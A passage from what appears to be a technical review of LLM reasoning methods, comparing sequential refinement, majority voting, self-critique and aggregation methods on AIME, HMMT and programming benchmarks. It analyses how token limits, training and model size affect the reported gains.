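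This only partly answers Gu and colleagues, because the comparison does not include a plain majority vote. Asking a model to find errors doesn't always lower its accuracy, however. Madaan and colleagues also tested a version of sequential refinement in which the model had to explain the errors in its solution before revising it. This raised o3-mini's score on AIME 2025 from 73.1% to 77.9%. The three other differences, two of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at most 1.3 points in either direction.

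Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, did compare chains with a vote at equal token limits, and their results contradict Gu and colleagues'. They ran five open models with three, six or nine attempts, each limited to 4,096 tokens. The chains beat the parallel vote in 29 of 30 comparisons on AIME and tied in the other. With six attempts, the scores were:

| Model | AIME 2024, chain | AIME 2024, parallel | AIME 2025, chain | AIME 2025, parallel |
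|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.7% | 56.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 40.0% | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 43.3% |

The 46.7-point gap for Qwen3-235B is far too large to be noise, but the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably explains most of it. Long chain-of-thought models often write more than 13,000 tokens on an AIME problem. The Qwen3 and Kimi models tested were versions without a long private trace, but they too can need more than 4,096 tokens for hard problems. When an independent attempt reaches the limit, its work is lost. In a chain, the next prompt begins "Wait, continue your analysis", so the model can resume where it stopped. Six linked attempts are therefore closer to one long attempt of 24,576 tokens than to six revisions.

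The parallel scores fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, the larger Qwen3 model did worse than the smaller one, which would be odd if both had finished their solutions. In a separate study described below, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with twice the token limit scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 with single attempts, compared with 30.0% for the 235-billion-parameter model here with a vote.

The gaps are smaller for the two gpt-oss models, which do reason at length, and some of these gaps are doubtful. In the main results, gpt-oss-120b scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 with a chain of six attempts. But Sharma and Chopra also report scores for seven ways of voting over the same number of linked attempts, and the best of these is 56.7%, the same as the parallel score. They do not explain the 10-point difference from the main result.

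A third comparison comes from competitive programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write, judge and revise programs, then tested it on 456 hard contest problems. With one attempt of about 60,000 tokens, it solved 34%.

They then increased the budget in two ways. In the sequential version, which ran for up to 16 rounds, the model judged its program eight times each round and revised it unless all eight verdicts were favourable. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 programs independently and chose the one with the most favourable verdicts. At 160,000 tokens, the sequential version solved about 49% of the problems and the parallel version about 45%. The sequential version stayed ahead at every budget and levelled off near 55% at about 500,000 tokens.

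### Why the results conflict

The four studies of reasoning models differ in several ways that could each change the winner:

| Study | What is equal | Tokens per attempt | How parallel attempts become one answer | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Number of solutions | Up to about 32,000; no set limit for Gemini | Majority vote | Parallel |
| Madaan and colleagues | Total tokens | Up to about 25,000 of reasoning | Condensed, then used for a new solution | About equal |
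| Sharma and Chopra | Token limit | Up to 4,096 | Vote | Sequential |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total tokens | About 60,000 for the first | The model's own verdicts | Sequential |

Comparing the methods by number of solutions instead of tokens favours parallel sampling, but perhaps not by much. In Tian and colleagues' experiment with QwQ-32B, four linked attempts used about 40,500 tokens. Four independent attempts would have used about 54,300, so the same token budget would allow three independent votes instead of four. Linked attempts save more tokens when later traces become very short, as they did in some of Gu and colleagues' chains, but those traces were part of the problem because the model shortened them by repeating itself.

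Independent attempts can all run at once, so they finish sooner than a sequential chain. A user who pays by the token and can wait an hour might reasonably choose the chain, but someone who needs an answer in minutes would choose a vote among independent attempts.

The token limit per attempt matters most when it is too low for the model to finish, because then any second prompt helps. A test of whether models can correct their mistakes should give the first attempt enough tokens to reach an answer.

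Differences in how answers are selected explain much of the disagreement between the mathematics and programming results. Correct solutions to an AIME problem end in the same number, so they can be counted as votes for one answer without extra compute. Because correct programs can look entirely different from one another, Zhang and colleagues had to rely on the model's imperfect verdicts instead. In a test with an earlier version of their model, choosing among eight programs by verdict solved about 48% of the problems, while a perfect choice among the same programs would have solved about 54%. Selection therefore limited their parallel version in a way that it would not limit a vote on AIME. Their sequential version also used verdicts that the model had been trained to give, whereas most models in the AIME comparisons had no such training.

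Differences in prompts could explain some of the remaining conflict. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the fifth linked attempt beat a ten-way vote and used fewer tokens. Their prompt showed the model its previous solution neutrally and told it to solve the problem independently. That instruction may discourage the copying that Gu and colleagues observed, although nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

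### Where a majority vote stops improving

Adding more independent attempts can't improve the vote on problems where the model's most frequent answer is wrong.

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how soon a vote can reach that limit. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.4% on HMMT 2025 with single attempts, 82.3% with a vote over four attempts, and 85.9% with a vote over 16. A vote over 64 attempts scored 85.1%, and a vote over 256 scored 84.7% and used more than 12 million tokens per problem. On AIME 2025, going from 16 to 256 attempts added only 1.5 points.

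Refinement isn't subject to this limit, because seeing an earlier solution can change which answer the model gives most often. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, tested both methods, and several others, on the small Qwen3 model mentioned above, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507:

| Method | Solutions written per problem | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
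|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 43.9% | 27.2% |
| Sequential refinement | 10 | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Independent attempts that the model approves | 160 | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Four attempts combined once | 5 | 56.5% | 36.2% |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 160 | 73.2% | 47.6% |

On AIME, the vote scored much higher than sequential refinement, but it used 16 times as many solutions. On the harder HMMT problems, refinement scored higher despite having fewer solutions. These scores are averages over four runs on 30 problems, so a four-point lead could be luck. Still, ten sequential solutions did about as well as 160 independent ones, and adding more solutions to the vote would hardly have changed that.

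The model's verdicts on its own solutions did little to help select correct ones. The model wrote and judged 160 solutions, but picking at random among those it approved raised accuracy by only four to six points over a single attempt.

### Combining parallel and sequential work

The last method in the table combines the two approaches. Recursive Self-Aggregation works as follows:

1. The model writes N independent solutions, the *population*.
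2. For each place in the next population, the method draws K of the current solutions at random and shows them to the model, which writes an improved one.
3. After T populations, the method picks one of the final solutions at random, without a vote.

Venkatraman and colleagues used N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, which makes 160 solutions. Setting both N and K to 1 gives ordinary sequential refinement. The largest improvement came from raising K from 1 to 2, and raising it beyond 3 added little. This fits Gu and colleagues' explanation. A model that sees one old solution can easily copy it, but when it sees two that disagree, it has to work out which is right.

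The solutions can be useful even when they're wrong. In one of Venkatraman and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four solutions the model was shown ruled out multiples of 5, but only the fourth also ruled out even numbers. The new solution used both facts, which left ten candidates, all products of powers of 3 and 7. Of these, 1, 21 and 81 end in 1, so it gave the answer 103. A vote would have counted only the final answers and ignored the useful step in the fourth solution.

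The method is also limited because it mostly spreads right answers that are already in the population. On the mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one right solution in the population stayed roughly constant from step to step, while the average accuracy of the solutions rose towards that share. A larger population is more likely to contain a right answer, but the answer then needs more steps, or a larger K, to spread.

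Venkatraman and colleagues found gains for long chain-of-thought models too, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20b. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts made the small model worse at combining solutions in four of five tests. When training also covered combining solutions, the model did better than the untrained one on every test except AIME.

Hu and colleagues took training much further. In PaCoRe (Parallel Coordinated Reasoning), the model writes many solutions at once, and the method keeps only their conclusions. The model then reads all the conclusions and writes either another set of solutions or a single final one. Because the reasoning traces don't accumulate, the model can use millions of tokens in total while each prompt stays within its context limit.

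They trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded a right final answer. For each mathematics problem, it read between 16 and 24 earlier solutions. They kept only problems on which fewer than 9 of 24 earlier solutions were right, so that following the majority would often fail. The results, with the vote for comparison, were:

| Method | Tokens per HMMT problem | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
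|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 4 | 193,000 | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| PaCoRe, 4 solutions, then 1 | 243,000 | 89.7% | 88.1% |
| Vote over 16 | 773,000 | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| PaCoRe, 16, then 1 | 869,000 | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, 32, then 4, then 1 | 1,796,000 | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Vote over 64 | 3,094,000 | 89.5% | 85.1% |

With similar compute, PaCoRe beat the vote by about six to seven points on HMMT. But the vote used the model from before the extra training, so some of the difference may simply come from the training having made the model better at mathematics. A vote over the trained model's first attempts would be a fairer baseline, but Hu and colleagues do not include one in this comparison.

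They also compared widening a single round with running a chain of single solutions, and found that widening used the computation better on HMMT. Training complicates this result too, because the model was trained to read 16 or more solutions at a time, never just one. The chain did better in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but their programming model was trained to judge and revise one program at a time. In both studies, the format closer to the model's training did better, so it is hard to say which is better in general.

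Zhang and colleagues did find that the two formats complement each other. When they ran 16 separate chains of up to 16 rounds and chose the program with the most favourable verdicts, the model solved about 61% of the problems, whereas a single chain had levelled off at 55%. This took 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 15 times as many as the single chain.

How well a hybrid works depends heavily on what it passes to the next round. In tests by Madaan and colleagues, o3-mini scored 72.1% on AIME 2025 when given two drafts chosen at random and 83.5% when given a summary of all the drafts. In another test, they passed on only wrong drafts, and accuracy dropped sharply, more so for o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training seems to reduce this weakness. PaCoRe's model became more likely, as training went on, to reach the right answer even when every solution it had read was wrong.

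## Whether the critique itself produces the gain

When a round of critique and refinement raises accuracy, the gain may come from the critique identifying a mistake or simply from the model trying again. A model that can reach the right answer after reading only wrong solutions may not need a critique to identify their errors. Which explanation is correct affects whether it is better to use compute on improving critiques or on producing more rewrites.

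Starting from scratch doesn't normally raise accuracy, so a second try here means one with the old solution in view. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the loop | If the critique finds the error | If a second try is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the critique but keep the old solution | Most of the gain disappears | The gain stays |
| Substitute a critique of some other solution | The gain disappears or becomes a loss | The gain changes little |
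| Use a critic that judges more accurately | The gain grows | The gain stays the same |
| Count only the rounds where the critique missed the error | Few repairs | About as many repairs as in other rounds |

The prompt comparisons by Gu and colleagues and by Madaan and colleagues had conflicting results, and Xu and colleagues' untrained 7B model never produced the verdict it was asked for. A new prompt can also change how likely a model is to change its answer, so a cleaner test removes the critique and keeps the rest of the loop the same.

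### The same loop with and without a critique

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, ran this test on mathematics. The model first writes eight independent solutions. Each solution then goes through four rounds of three steps:

1. The model continues or rewrites its previous solution.
2. It criticises the result, or confirms it if it finds no error.
3. It writes a corrected solution with the result and the critique in view.

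A majority vote over the eight final solutions gives the answer. In the version without a critique, the model skips step 2 and corrects the solution directly. Bilal and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the table, "vote" means a vote over eight first attempts, and AMC is the easier contest that qualifies students for AIME.

| Test | 7B, vote | 7B, no critique | 7B, critique | 1.5B, vote | 1.5B, no critique | 1.5B, critique |
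|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.67% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.67% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 6.67% |
| AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| MATH-500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Average | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 13.2% | 21.9% | 25.7% |

The critique helped in nine of the ten comparisons and made no difference in the tenth. On AIME the gains are tiny. The small model's rise from 0% to 6.67% amounts to two problems, and across both models and both years the critique added four correct answers out of 120.

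The averages are more informative. Rewriting without a critique beat the vote by 3.7 points for the 7B model and 8.7 points for the 1.5B model. The critique added another 1.9 and 3.8 points, respectively, so about a third of the total gain over the vote depended on it.

Even that share may be too high. The full loop calls the model 104 times per problem, the version without a critique calls it 72 times, and the vote calls it only eight times. Bilal and colleagues conclude that the critique does more than increase the token budget, but removing it also cut the number of calls by nearly a third. They acknowledge that they did not give the vote the same compute as the full loop.

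None of the models was a long chain-of-thought model either, so a separate critique may have added checks that such a model would already make in its trace.

In the geometry problem Bilal and colleagues use to illustrate the method, the model had the right answer before any critique, although they write that the critique rescued a wrong line of reasoning. The triangle ABC has AB = BC, so its angles at A and C are equal, and with 124° at B each of them is 28°. The model got 28° this way in the first round. In the second, it muddled the argument, and its critique proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make x equal to −34°. The "corrected" solution still answered 28°, but it put the 124° at A, which is impossible because the angle at C would have to be 124° as well.

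In the same example, another of the eight solutions was right after the second and third rounds but wrong after the fourth, and the critique did not flag the change. For some models and rounds, the correction step turned more individual solutions from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though much of this loss did not show up in the answers chosen by vote.

### The verdict and the advice

A critique's verdict can raise accuracy even if the model never reads the critique's advice. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and a critic approves 80% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones. The model keeps approved solutions and otherwise starts from scratch. It keeps a correct solution 40% of the time. It starts again 50% of the time and succeeds in half of those cases, which adds another 25%. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 65%.

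In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics in a way that partly separates these effects. Their solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a long chain-of-thought model, and the critic started as a copy of it. They fine-tuned the critic on about 10,000 example critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. In the last stage, they added a reward for useful advice. When the critic rejected a wrong solution, the solver wrote eight new ones, and the critic's extra reward was the fraction that were correct.

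In the tests, the solver rewrote only the solutions that the critic rejected:

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 49.1% | 67.6% | 77.7% |
| The solver itself | 50.0% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.3% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts | 55.1% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| Then also rewarded for useful advice | 56.3% | 72.8% | 80.3% |

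On AIME 2025, the fully trained critic raised accuracy by 7.2 points, or about two problems, compared with 0.9 for self-critique. In a preliminary run, self-critique reached 52.1%, a gain of 2.9 points. A second try alone would not explain the trained critic's larger gain, so the better critic clearly helped. But a critic rewarded only for its verdicts had already produced 6.0 of the 7.2 points. Rewarding its advice as well added the remaining 1.2 and slightly lowered the other two scores.

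The test of the advice reward is fairer on Qwen2.5-14B, which does not write long traces, because Tang and colleagues also gave another version of the model the same amount of extra training without the reward. The version with the reward scored 21.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 19.6% for the version without it, and led by 1.3 and 2.1 points on the other two tests. So training for useful advice seems to help a little, at least for this model.

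In another test, the critic's verdicts alone helped nearly as much as the whole critique. Tang and colleagues took 64 of the long chain-of-thought model's solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, discarded those the critic rejected, and held a vote among the rest. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 68.1% without any model reading the critic's advice.

This doesn't prove that the advice was useless in the rewrites. During reinforcement learning, the average critique grew from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the critic became better at locating the first wrong step in a solution. Its advice may have improved even before training rewarded that advice. Testing whether the advice helped would require having the solver redo the same rejected solutions without seeing the critique.

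### Critiques from other models

RealCritic, a benchmark from January 2025, measures a critique's quality by its effect on later performance, according to *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It tests models both on criticising their own solutions (self-critique) and on criticising another model's (cross-critique). This is more demanding than checking the critique's verdict, but its measure also includes repairs that a second try would have made anyway.

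*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts directly, using 37 models and nine tests, including AIME. Its measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of approved solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier approves 90% of its right solutions and 60% of its wrong ones, then about 69% of the approved solutions are right, a gain of nine percentage points. If the verifier approves 90% of both right and wrong solutions, the gain is zero.

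For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the gain was largest when they judged solutions from other model families, smaller for solutions from their own family, and minimal for their own solutions. A model accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have few errors left to find because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. However, a model from another family also makes different errors, which may be easier to spot. The study also capped outputs at 8,192 tokens and discarded those without a final answer, so it left out many of the longest attempts.

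### What happens when the model knows its faults

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested how well models revise when someone supplies the faults. RefineBench has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, about a third of them in mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and a response passes only if it satisfies every item. Models revised their responses up to four times, either unaided or with feedback on the items they had failed:

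| Model | First response | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

In science, technology and mathematics, most leading reasoning models' scores changed by −1.2 to +2.5 points when they revised unaided. Given half of the checklist items as feedback, models fixed most of those faults but struggled with the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when given the complete checklist but no advice on how to meet it. These models could evidently revise well once they knew what to fix.

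But the checklists contain more information than a self-critique could. Language models wrote most of them with access to the reference answer, so an item for a mathematics problem may reveal part of the solution. The unaided results also don't hold for every contest, since Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its answers on AIME 2024 in the same study.

DeepSeek-R1's unaided revisions may have failed because the model mostly confirmed its old reasoning instead of looking for another approach. Its reasoning traces shrank by about 70% after the first response. The published counts imply that its first revision corrected about 3% of its wrong answers and changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

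Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee a correction either. *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 study summarised in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), found that models can keep wrong answers even after targeted critiques written with knowledge of the right answer. Still, a good critique can redirect a model at the right place. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tested Olmo-3 models with up to 32,768 tokens per solution and found that their predictions changed at the sentences containing errors when they were given a critique, but not when they were given only a reference.

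### Whether a model sees its own errors

If models overlook mistakes because they made them, then showing them the same mistakes as someone else's work should help. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

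The measure is 0% if the label makes no difference and 100% if the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error eliminated most of this, so these models could often correct the error but did not begin to do so on their own.

Long chain-of-thought models showed a much smaller blind spot, and sometimes none. On solutions containing real errors made by language models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B recovered 65.6% of the time when the error was in its own reply and 62.5% when it came from the user. The 8B version recovered 48.9% and 49.1% of the time. On trivial questions, however, the 8B version had a large blind spot, recovering from 46.2% of errors in its own reply and 90.6% of errors from the user.

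This matters for the critique loop because the prompt for a new round usually presents the old solution as text to review. An ordinary model may gain a lot from seeing the solution in the prompt instead of in its own reply. A long chain-of-thought model has less to gain, since it recovers from many errors about as well in either place. The 70B model failed on more than a third of the genuine errors wherever they appeared, so their location was not its main problem.

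Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The other experiments used planted errors, which may be easier to notice than mistakes that come from a model's own misunderstanding.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) separates finding an error from fixing it. In four models without long reasoning, the main weakness was failing to notice errors while writing. But even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. A critique that correctly locates the error may therefore leave most wrong answers uncorrected.

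Neither study tested errors in a trace of ten thousand tokens. Tsui's solutions were short, and the models had only 1,024 tokens to continue them.

### How much to credit to the critique

A cue to reconsider can raise accuracy without any critique. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding one raised accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. These counts imply that the models corrected about 23% of their wrong answers and changed about 23% of their right ones to wrong. Accuracy rose because they began with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The study takes the larger number of corrections as a sign that the changes were not random flipping, but the figures give no evidence that the models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

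Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, came closer to separating the causes. They had one model review another's draft, review an empty draft with the same layout, or answer from scratch. The total gain then splits exactly into three parts:

gain = (real draft − empty draft) + (empty draft − from scratch) + (from scratch − original answer).

On GPQA Diamond, a science test, Gemini Flash Lite scored 61.6% alone, and GPT-5-mini scored 79.3% when it reviewed Gemini's drafts. Of that 17.7-point gain, 14.6 points came from GPT-5-mini being better at the questions. Using the review layout with an empty draft lowered the score by 1.5 points, and the content of the drafts added 4.5, which could be chance. In programming, weak drafts did more harm than empty ones.

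When the same model writes and reviews a solution, any average gain must come from the earlier solution, the critique, or the request to review. Wu, Wang and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B that the earlier solution alone can be enough to produce a gain.

On AIME, self-critique adds perhaps one to three points for long chain-of-thought models not trained to critique, and some of that gain may come from rewriting the solution rather than from the critique. A trained critic adds several more points, probably in large part because it is better at choosing which solutions to redo. Accurate information about a solution's errors can improve results far more, but models seldom produce it about their own work.

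A decisive experiment would start every condition from the same first solutions and rewrite the same ones each time, with equal context length and an equal token limit. Only the critique would differ:

- **Real:** the model's own critique of that solution.
- **Empty:** text of the same length and layout, with the same verdict but no comment on the mathematics.
- **Shuffled:** a real critique with the same verdict, taken from a different problem.

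If the real and empty critiques worked equally well, the advice in the real critique would not explain any of the gain. If the shuffled critique did worse than the empty one, the model would be following advice without checking it. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes placebo critiques of this kind for small programming models, and in a related experiment, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that generic diagnostic comments could not replace real test results. Self-critique in mathematics has no test results, so the programming experiments can't establish whether the critique itself produces the gain there.

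The experiment would need many runs, since the effect may be only one or two percentage points. With 60 AIME problems, about 80 runs per problem in each condition would keep the standard deviation of the difference between two conditions to at most one percentage point.

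## How the gain differs between small and large models

Either small or large models could gain more from extra rounds of self-critique and refinement. Small models make more mistakes, so they might keep improving over more rounds. Large models judge solutions better, so each round might repair a larger share of their mistakes and spoil fewer right answers.

Two experiments on the 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen found opposite effects of model size. When Tian and colleagues simply asked the models to answer again, the 32B version gained more. After Xu and colleagues' critique training, the 7B version gained far more from the refinement rounds.

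### Why points gained can't settle the question

Suppose a round repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones for both a small and a large model. The small model starts at 40% accuracy and gains 5.2 points. The large one starts at 80% and gains 0.4. Even if the large model were much better at revising, repairing 20% of wrong answers and spoiling 1% of right ones, it would gain 3.2 points, still less than the small model.

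The repair and harm rates are a better guide, but they also depend on which problems the model gets wrong. A small model gets many fairly easy problems wrong, and some of those mistakes are easy to repair. A large model has already solved those problems, so its remaining mistakes are on harder ones.

A fair comparison therefore needs to give each model problems that it solves about as often as the other models solve theirs. This means giving larger models harder problems. If every model got the same problems, one might solve a problem half the time while another had almost no chance of solving it.

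### Checks inside a trace, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Lee, Kang and colleagues matched problems this way in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*. They tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Gemma 4 models on 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. Each model attempted each problem 16 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. They kept only the model-problem pairs with a success rate between 25% and 75%.

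On these problems, they ran the comparison from the first section, in which half the continuations start with a checking word such as "wait" and a ban on such words applies to the other half. It relies on the *value* of a point s in a trace, which is the share of continuations from there that reach the right answer:

V(s) = right continuations / N, with N = 8.

If three of eight continuations succeed after "wait" and one of eight succeeds under the ban, the check raises the success rate by 3/8 − 1/8, or 25 percentage points.

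They also measured how widely the final answers vary, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a. (They add a small correction for having only eight.) Entropy is zero when all eight agree and about 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers.

Checks helped most where the model's answers varied. On average, value rose and entropy fell after a check, so the model was settling on a right answer it could already reach. The effect also grew with model size.

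This is good evidence for the second expectation, with some reservations. The ban lasts for the rest of the trace, so the comparison also includes the effect of every later check. The ban also removes ordinary words such as "might" and "seems", which larger models may depend on more. The smallest model probably solved few AIME problems often enough to qualify, so its result may come from a small and unusual set of problems.

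In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them at four points, and added one of three texts:

- A prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?"
- A hint from a much stronger model that left out the answer.
- A hint for an unrelated problem.

When every continuation had been failing, an unrelated hint did little, a prompt to reconsider helped modestly, and a relevant hint helped far more. Larger models generally made better use of hints. The benefit seemed to drop for the largest model in each family, but the drop disappeared when that model and the next smaller one were compared only on problems they shared. Differences in the mix of problems could likewise make refinement look less useful for large models than it is.

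Eight continuations can miss rare successes. Of 76 points in Qwen3-4B's failed traces that had no success in eight continuations, 28 had at least one success in 64 continuations. Prompting the model to reconsider still helped little at these points. Liu and colleagues' 80-round chains could benefit from such small chances of success, but a loop of two or three rounds probably can't.

Small models may therefore need information they can't supply themselves. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to send short factual questions to stronger models, and its pass@8 on 1,158 hard problems rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. A training method that focused on uncertain points in the model's own reasoning left pass@8 at 21.6%. However, in the RefineBench tests described in the previous section, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that feedback identifying which faults to fix helped most models greatly, but not the smaller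 ones.

### Round by round at 4 and 8 billion parameters

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, followed Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B over several rounds of correction. Their method, UPTURN, works as follows:

1. A very small network estimates whether an attempt is right.
2. If the attempt looks wrong, another small network picks a paragraph break, and the method deletes everything after it.
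3. The method adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely.", and the model continues from there.

The model never writes a critique. In the experiment with repeated rounds, Jeon and colleagues made every attempt eligible for correction and compared two rules. One always replaced the old attempt with the new one. The other replaced it only if the first network rated the new attempt higher, and stopped when the answer repeated.

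The first correction produced most of the improvement under both rules. With automatic replacement, Qwen3-4B kept improving through the third round, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second and then declined slightly, though it stayed above its first-round score. With selective acceptance, both models did better in the first round, but further rounds did not raise their scores and sometimes lowered them slightly.

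This fits the expectation that smaller models benefit for longer. The comparison also avoids the problem of unequal starting points, since the 4B model began with an average accuracy of 42.1% on the six tests and the 8B with 41.4%, but they were this close only because Jeon and colleagues limited each attempt to 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-4B averaged about 7,700 tokens per attempt on AIME 2024, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 5.8% on that exam under this limit, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 82.8% with far longer traces.

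With one round, UPTURN added 14.1 points for the 4B model and 16.9 for the 8B. The gains fell to 5.3 and 5.0 when the limit doubled and vanished when it tripled. Much of the gain therefore came from getting unfinished attempts to reach an answer.

Other correction methods in the same study give different orderings of the two sizes. These are averages over the six tests, with up to 16,384 new tokens for each correction:

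| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts, up to 8,192 tokens | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Short written reflection, then a new solution | 64.5% | 49.3% |
| Second attempt with the whole first attempt in view | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| UPTURN | 65.3% | 64.9% |

The smaller model is 15 points ahead with written reflection and 9 points behind when the second attempt includes the whole first one. The small decline in Qwen3-8B's third round is very weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the differences between methods are so large.

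Other evidence on the number of rounds comes from less similar procedures. *Magenta* (2026) checks solutions with Lean, a formal proof language. After the first attempt, K2-Horizon-7B needed up to two more rounds on AIME 2025, four on AIME 2026 and nine on HMMT 2026. The 375B version never needed more than one extra round. The loop continues when a solution fails the Lean check, so the smaller model uses more rounds because more of its early attempts fail. *From Implicit Exploration to Structured Reasoning* (2025) found that GPT-4o did best after one refinement and a smaller "mini" model after two, but neither is a long chain-of-thought model.

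### Larger models judge better, but their mistakes are harder to see

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how a model's judgement grows with its size. Each model wrote 128 answers to every GSM8K problem and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The *generation-verification gap* works like the verifier gain from the previous section, with highly rated answers counted as approved. The *relative gap* divides this, problem by problem, by the room for improvement:

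relative gap = average of (accuracy of kept answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers).

These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family, keeping answers that scored at least 8:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
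| 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

From 4B parameters upwards, the gain in points hardly changes, while the relative gap roughly doubles. Judgement would therefore appear to stop improving at 4B if measured only in points. Song and colleagues describe the relative gap as rising steadily with training compute, although the 7B model here has a smaller relative gap than the 4B model.

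Self-critique seems to require a minimum model size on some tasks. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering answers by the model's own verdicts raised Qwen-2-72B's accuracy by 17 points from 8.8%, but did nothing for the 7B version. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar threshold in training. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters often revised correct solutions into wrong ones, while models with at least 12 billion made better use of repeated feedback.

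Song and colleagues studied models that had not yet been trained as assistants and limited answers to 512 tokens. When they repeated part of the work on chat models, the steady rise often disappeared. Extending the trend to long chain-of-thought models would be risky.

They also varied the sizes of the solver and the judge separately. A larger judge increased the gap, but a larger solver reduced it because its mistakes were harder to detect. In self-critique, the same model is both solver and judge, so the two effects work against each other as the model grows.

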